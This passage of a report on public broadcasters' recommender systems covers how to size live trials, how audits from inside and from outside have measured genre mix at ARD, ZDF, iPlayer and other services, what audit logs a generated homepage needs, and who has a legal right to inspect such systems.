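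A separate experiment can show whether extra exposure leads to extra viewing. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Netflix assigned users to eight groups of about a million and gave each group more titles from one category, such as films or series, in place of other titles chosen at random. After five weeks, the researchers could estimate what people watched more and less of because of the change. Routine tests of Netflix's algorithms change the prominence of titles by about as much as this experiment did.

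### How many people, for how long

Most broadcasters are too small to detect an effect like GenPage's. With two groups of n people each, the margin of error on a relative change in average viewing is approximately

margin = 1.96 · s · √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of viewing between people, divided by the average. Suppose s is 1.5, since some people watch a great deal and many watch little. With about 33,000 people per group, as for each personalised method at ARD, the margin is 2.3%. That trial could not show that a loss was below 1% unless the estimate was a gain of more than 1.3%.

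To narrow the margin to 0.5%, each group would need about 690,000 people. To distinguish a change of 0.24% from zero, each would need at least three million, which is more than the roughly 2.7 million people ARD Mediathek reaches in a day. Adjusting for how much each person watched before the trial would cut the number needed by 64% if earlier and later viewing had a correlation of 0.8, so 250,000 people per group would be enough for a margin of 0.5%.

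Measuring exposure takes far fewer people than measuring viewing, because the service controls exposure and it varies less. If the share of attention going to public-interest programmes has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, 33,000 users give a margin of error of less than 0.2 points. A broadcaster can therefore find out fairly quickly whether its pages meet a duty, but it takes longer to find out how much the duty reduces viewing.

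These costs have led ZDF to consider simulation. TUM's *Simulating Engagement with ZDF Recommendations* (2025) advertises a student project to model users' behaviour, on the grounds that live tests "can be costly and limited in scope". Simulations could help eliminate weak versions before a trial, but they can't show how comedy fans will respond to more documentaries, because whoever builds the simulated fans has to assume the answer.

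The ARD and GenPage tests ran for two weeks, which is long enough to measure the mix on the page but short for measuring habits. Viewers may try an unfamiliar row out of curiosity and then ignore it, or ignore it for a month and then come to rely on it. Plotting the effect week by week would help tell these cases apart, provided the team fixes the end date in advance. If the team instead checks every day for two weeks and stops at the first significant result, a change with no effect will appear to have one about a fifth of the time.

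Netflix has used a cumulative holdback, a design that suits longer trials. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* describes an experiment that covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. A control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it. A broadcaster could keep a small group on its old homepage for six months and measure the combined effect of the generator and all its daily updates. Shifts too small to notice in separate tests would add up to a visible effect.

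The broadcaster could test whether tastes have changed by ending the trial with a week or two in which both groups see the same page, laid out by editors. If people who had the generator still watch more documentaries, they have probably acquired a habit. If the difference disappears, they were watching more because of what the generator showed them. Both outcomes satisfy a duty to offer variety, but only a lasting difference would support a claim that the service broadens people's tastes.

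A long trial can understate the benefit of exploration if both recommenders train on the same data. Suppose the generator recommends a little-known documentary and viewers like it. If the old recommender trains on those responses, it will start recommending the documentary too, which shrinks the measured difference between the systems. Each system should therefore train only on its own group's responses. To measure how exploration affects the programmes themselves, the broadcaster can also split the catalogue at random and have each group's system explore a different half.

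Separate data also make the trial more like the service after launch, when the generator will learn from its own pages. Over several months, such a trial could show whether the share of documentaries holds steady or falls a little with each update.

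## Auditing the running service

An audit checks whether the service the public uses, including the rows that editors fill, meets its duties, whereas a live trial compares versions of the service. There seems to be no published audit of a generated homepage, so the examples come from services that combined editors' choices with simpler recommenders.

### An audit from inside

One of the largest German public broadcasters gave de Zoeten and colleagues 2022 data on its video catalogue, personalised recommendations and viewers' clicks. They assigned each video to education, information, culture or entertainment. They left out advice, the fifth category in the remit, because it made up less than 1% of recommendations and clicks. They also left out children's programmes because these were not labelled by subject.

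| | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, by number of videos | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Catalogue, by running time | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Algorithm's recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Clicks on algorithm's recommendations | 38% | under 1% | 8% | 54% |
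| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

Compared with the catalogue, both the editors and the algorithm recommended a far smaller share of information and a far larger share of entertainment. The editors favoured entertainment more than the algorithm did, while the algorithm also favoured education.

Clicks largely followed what the service showed, and De Zoeten and colleagues conclude that recommendations shape viewing much more than viewers' own preferences do. That may be right, but viewers were not randomly assigned to different recommendations. A personalised algorithm shows more documentaries to people who like them, so clicks would match recommendations even if viewers chose entirely by taste and the algorithm only predicted that taste well.

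Culture made up 18% of the clicks that followed a search, well above its share of either kind of recommendation. De Zoeten and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommendations underserve people who want culture. The difference may also arise because people tend to search for titles they have already heard of.

The figures for editors are the least certain. The broadcaster supplied no record of the editors' recommendations, so the researchers reconstructed them from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The archive had complete data for only 11 of the 15 days. The researchers also didn't know each recommendation's exact position or whether people had seen it, so the table counts recommendations rather than exposure.

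The researchers put each video in only one category, although a comedy or a documentary can both inform and entertain. This matters most for categories with small shares. If a fifth of the algorithm's educational recommendations were documentaries about current affairs, counting them as information would have raised the algorithm's share of information from 3% to about 12%.

### The yardstick decides the verdict

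De Zoeten and colleagues call recommendations unbiased if their mix matches the catalogue's. A simple way to measure how far they are from that is

distance = ½ · Σ |share of category c in the recommendations − share of c in the yardstick|

The distance is the share of recommendations that would have to move to another category to match the catalogue. For the editors, the differences from the catalogue are 8, 36, 8 and 51 percentage points, which add up to 103. The distance is half that sum, or about 0.52. For the algorithm it is about 0.49, which is slightly better by this measure.

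A comparison with television schedules gives a different result. De Zoeten and colleagues quote the programme mix on ZDF and on Das Erste, ARD's main channel. The source has no figure for culture, so the comparison covers only education, information and entertainment, with each mix rescaled to total 100%.

| Yardstick | Editors' distance | Algorithm's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, by number of videos | 0.52 | 0.49 |
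| Catalogue, by running time | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Das Erste's schedule | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| ZDF's schedule | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Education explains the reversal. After rescaling, it makes up 46% of the algorithm's recommendations but only 6% of Das Erste's schedule, so educational recommendations count heavily against the algorithm, even though education officials might welcome them. Dropping culture does not explain the reversal, because the algorithm is still closer to the catalogue over the same three categories, by 0.47 to 0.54.

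There is little reason to treat either the catalogue or the television schedule as the right yardstick. A homepage that matched the catalogue would give 42% of its places to information videos, many of them short news items that are soon out of date. Editors make the television schedule, so using it as the yardstick favours them. The German treaty lists the parts of the remit without setting a share for each. A broadcaster's board therefore has to choose the yardstick, and should do so before it sees the results.

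Some findings hold whichever yardstick the board chooses. Information makes up at least 22% of every yardstick but no more than 6% of either the editors' or the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm's share of entertainment is also closer to all four yardsticks than the editors' share, which supports de Zoeten and colleagues' suggestion that broadcasters test greater use of algorithmic recommendations.

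The shortage of information may be partly deliberate. Schneiders and Stark write in *Nachrichtenvielfalt aus Publikumssicht* that ZDF and other public broadcasters have been cautious about letting algorithms recommend news. If a rule kept news out of the personalised rows, the 3% reflects that rule and not what the model learned, but the category counts alone can't show whether this happened.

### Audits from outside

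Researchers who get no data from a broadcaster can still study its pages. PSM-AP, a project on public service media in six countries, did this for ten streaming services. According to PSM-AP's *Streaming Public Service Television*, the broadcasters did not publish detailed data on what their services promoted, and no country had a consistent archive of the homepages, so the researchers took their own screenshots from 13 to 19 November 2023.

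Bruun, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing Public Service Media on Demand*, used new or neutral accounts to count what each service showed before the viewer scrolled. Seven of the ten services showed no news there. On the same companies' main television channels, news made up 12% to 64% of prime-time programmes. Most services led with fiction and entertainment, much as Netflix does. The two Danish services, DRTV and TV 2 Play, had a broader mix.

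Counting places can make a page look more varied than it is. Over the week, ITVX and Channel 4's service each filled 35 places with only 14 different programmes, and one programme filled most of Channel 4's documentary places. An auditor should therefore report the number of different programmes as well as each genre's share of places.

A count like this can also be directly relevant to a broadcaster's duties. RTBF's contract requires figures on how prominently its algorithm features authors and artists from French-speaking Belgium. Foreign productions filled 72% of the top of RTBF's Auvio, and most of them came from other French-speaking countries. The screenshots can't show whether the algorithm or an editor chose those programmes, and a week is too short to judge compliance with a five-year contract.

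*Not That Personal* (2026) reports how far six services adapted their pages to viewers. The project created four accounts on each service. Three were each used to play a single genre (quiz and game shows, crime series or documentaries), and the fourth played nothing. Personalisation was light on VRT MAX, Auvio, RaiPlay and Poland's TVP VOD, somewhat stronger on DRTV, and strong only on the BBC's iPlayer.

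On iPlayer, the rows "Recommended for you" and "If you liked…" contained almost nothing outside the genre that each account had watched. An interviewee at the BBC thought its small catalogue kept viewers from going down a "rabbit hole", and the whole page did mix personal and editorial choices. But an auditor checking a diversity duty would want to examine those two rows separately.

Some rows looked more personal than they were. RaiPlay offered every test account a row for people who had watched the drama *Mare fuori*, though none had been used to watch it. TVP VOD showed a "Recommended for you" row to the account with no history. An engineer reading the software's settings could easily miss this, but an auditor using a test account would see it immediately.

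The six services may look different today. After the tests, DRTV made logging in compulsory, RaiPlay adopted a new algorithm and VRT began using a bandit algorithm to choose the programmes at the top of its page. The test accounts also gave the recommenders much less viewing data than someone who watches every evening would, since the researchers required each account to watch only two or three programmes a week.

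Test accounts have other limits that better timing wouldn't fix. Three invented viewers can show that a service is able to produce a narrow page, but not how many real people receive one. They also can't show what real viewers looked at or clicked. The researchers used laptops, so they did not see the television app. If two accounts get different pages, the cause may be an A/B test that put them in different groups.

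A simple remedy for that last problem is to create several accounts with identical histories. If identical accounts differ in 10% of their programmes and accounts with different histories differ in 15%, much of the apparent personalisation is ordinary variation. This check matters even more for a model that adjusts the page to each click, because two testers who scroll at different speeds or open different programmes may get different rows.

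### What to record about a generated page

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, distinguishes three kinds of audit. Code audits review the software and the model's parameters, outcome audits analyse how the system's decisions affect different groups, and process audits examine governance, documentation and design decisions. An auditor would learn little about GenPage's pages from reading its code, because the model's choices depend on about 200 million learned parameters. Outcome and process audits are more promising, but they need good records.

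Wang and colleagues do not describe an audit log for GenPage. Its design suggests what one should contain, though, and some of the data already exist. Each training example includes the viewer's history and circumstances, the page in layout order, and what the viewer did with it. An auditor would need these records:

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every row and item generated, its position, and whether it reached the screen | How much exposure each programme and provider had |
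| The full prompt for each request, including the viewer's latest actions | What the model knew when it composed the page |
| The lists of eligible rows and titles, and the tokens each rule blocked | Whether a rule or the model kept a programme off the page |
| The versions of the model, reward and rules in use | Which change came before a shift in the mix |
| Who changed a rule or target, when and why | Who is responsible for the decision |

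Suppose a regional documentary reached almost nobody in March. The log could reveal any of four causes:

1. The documentary was missing from the lists of eligible titles, perhaps because its licence had expired.
2. A rule blocked it, such as a cap on programmes from one provider.
3. The rules permitted it, but the model always scored something else higher.
4. The model put it on many pages, but in a ninth row that few viewers reached.

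An outsider working from screenshots would see much the same absence in every case, but the remedy may be to renew a licence, relax a cap, change the training or move a row.

The log also lets an auditor replay a page. The live version of GenPage makes no random choices, so the same model, prompt, lists and rules should produce the same page again, though tiny numerical differences between computers could occasionally change the outcome of a near-tie. An auditor could regenerate a thousand randomly chosen pages from the log. If many came out differently, the log would be incomplete or wrong.

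To allow this, the broadcaster has to keep each day's version of the model. With 200 million parameters at two bytes each, a version takes 0.4 gigabytes, and a year of daily versions takes 146 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The prompts take more space, but a random sample of them is enough for most purposes.

Replaying old requests on a newer model can show why a figure has changed. Suppose public-interest programmes got 26% of attention in January and 23% in June:

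| Model | Requests and catalogue | Attention to public-interest programmes |
|---|---|---|
| January | January | 26% |
| June | January | 24% |
| June | June | 23% |

About two of the three lost percentage points come from the model and one from changes in viewers, catalogue and season. Only the first two rows compare models under the same conditions. The broadcaster has to estimate attention on the replayed pages from positions, because no viewers see those pages.

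To check whether a service treats groups differently, an auditor can compare matched users, such as viewers in two regions who use the same device, watch about the same amount and have a similar mix of genres. If viewers in one region get 20% fewer regional programmes, the auditor can replay their pages with only the region changed, as in the tests with synthetic profiles. If the pages barely change, the difference probably comes from something else in their histories or from the lists of eligible titles.

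Such records are sensitive, since a viewing history can reveal someone's politics or illness. To protect viewers, the German broadcaster deleted half of its click records at random before handing them over. This hardly affects each category's share of clicks, but it ruins any analysis of sequences. The chance that ten consecutive clicks all remain is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A broadcaster could instead keep the full records on its own computers, let approved auditors run their analyses there, and release only results for large groups.

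### Why an annual audit is too slow

If a service updates its model daily, as GenPage does, an annual audit of a single day would cover one version out of 365. De Zoeten and colleagues already call for continuous monitoring because recommendations and viewing may shift with outside events. Changes in the model can also be too small to notice from one day to the next. Suppose public-interest programmes start with 26% of attention, the minimum is 25%, and each daily update lowers their share by 0.01 percentage points. Day-to-day comparisons would not raise an alarm, but the share would fall below the minimum after 100 days. Monitoring should therefore compare each version with both the previous day's and a fixed reference, such as the last version that editors fully reviewed.

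If a broadcaster monitors five duties every day and raises an alarm whenever a measurement falls outside its usual 95% range, it will get about 91 false alarms a year. With limits of three standard deviations, and measurements that follow a bell curve, it will get about five. A small, lasting change takes longer to detect with these wider limits, so the broadcaster should also watch the average over several weeks.

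When an alarm goes off, someone should check the pages before blaming the model, because news may rightly take attention away from culture in, for example, an election week. For a duty owed to each viewer over a month, software can recalculate every day how many viewers were shown too little of the required content in the previous 30 days. The broadcaster can then find out before the month ends if a new version has stopped showing news to a tenth of its audience.

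### ZDF's public explanations

ZDF has a public website about its recommenders, algorithmen.zdf.de. Grün described it in 2023 as a place to explain where ZDF uses algorithms, how they work and which metrics it applies, and to be open about their weaknesses. Grün's principle was that "whatever we do must be publicly explained". The site covered individual uses, such as the row that begins "Because you…", and what ZDF had learned from trying to reduce popularity bias. It also explained that each metric's importance varied by use.

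Schneiders and Stark relied on such pages to report that ZDF's recommenders mainly optimised viewing volume but also took diversity into account. Because the information came from ZDF, their account doesn't independently confirm that the recommenders worked as described. Readers can learn that ZDF measures coverage, but they cannot recalculate it. For outsiders to check these claims, a broadcaster would have to publish its formulas, targets, regular results and a dated list of changes to the model.

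These accounts of the site date from 2023 and 2024, and ZDF's services are changing. In March 2026, the Television Council, which supervises ZDF, opened a formal review of planned changes to ZDF's online services, including closer work with ARD and Deutschlandradio on Streaming OS, their shared technical infrastructure. Once several broadcasters use the same recommender, one broadcaster's website will no longer be enough to explain every decision. Each broadcaster will have to publish its own settings alongside the shared method.

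A coalition of civil society groups responded in May with D64's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zivilgesellschaftlicher Organisationen im Rahmen des Drei-Stufen-Tests* (2026). The groups ask for cross-broadcaster personalisation that uses little data, and for a common, publicly documented structure for programme labels. Their statement does not discuss the transparency of ZDF's own recommenders, but common labels would let auditors count "education" the same way at ARD and ZDF.

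### Who has a right to look?

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish their annual audit reports, though they may remove confidential information. Researchers can also apply through a national regulator for unpublished platform data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or ways of reducing them. A further EU regulation, in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure. In 2026, researchers have a legal route to the kind of records that PSM-AP lacked.

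Neither rule covers Netflix or a broadcaster's own player, so a researcher may have a stronger claim to see TikTok's data than to see a public broadcaster's. This difference makes sense for illegal uploads, but less sense for checking whether a publicly funded homepage serves everyone. RTBF is closer than most broadcasters to filling the gap because its annual evaluation is compulsory.

German law gives outsiders a weaker basis for demanding information. § 31a of the treaty, in the text published by the state of Saxony, requires the greatest possible transparency towards the public. Broadcasters must publish their statutes, guidelines and other information of essential importance, while protecting personal data and trade secrets. The clause does not mention algorithms. One could argue that information about a recommender behind half of the viewing from ZDF's start page is of essential importance,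 but the wording leaves a broadcaster plenty of room to disagree.

The broadcasters' own boards have more power. Under § 31, they oversee whether the broadcasters fulfil the remit, and set quality standards and standardised procedures for checking them, which must be public. A board could use this power to require the logs and monitoring needed to audit a generated page, but its members may not be able to interpret the results. § 31d requires the administrative boards to have enough knowledge of auditing, business, law, and media economics or media studies, but does not mention software or statistics. It also provides money for training, including training by outside experts.

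The new Media Council, which evaluates the broadcasters every two years, could be a suitable outside auditor. It was constituted on 14 April 2026, according to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Medienrat nimmt unter Vorsitz von Nathalie Wappler seine Arbeit auf* (2026). Its deputy chair, Jeanette Hofmann, is a professor of internet policy. Politik & Kultur's *Die Qualität im Blick* reports that the Council will consider the balance and diversity of topics and opinions, and how much culture, education, information, advice and entertainment contribute to the whole.

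The heads of the state governments expect broadcasters to promptly give the Council all the information it needs. This expectation is weaker than the enforceable right to information that the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung considers necessary for a meaningful audit. The Council should also ask for records early. If a broadcaster updated its page generator daily, there would be about 730 versions between two reports, and nobody could reconstruct the old pages from the latest version.

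Johnson, Bruun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Service Media in the Age of Platforms*, recommend independent evaluation of public broadcasters that takes personalisation into account. They also want national archives to preserve streaming services as they do television channels. An archive can keep the one broadcast that everybody received from a television channel, but a personalised service has no single version to keep. The archive would have to save the pages generated each day for a fixed set of published test profiles, along with the broadcaster's figures for its real audience.
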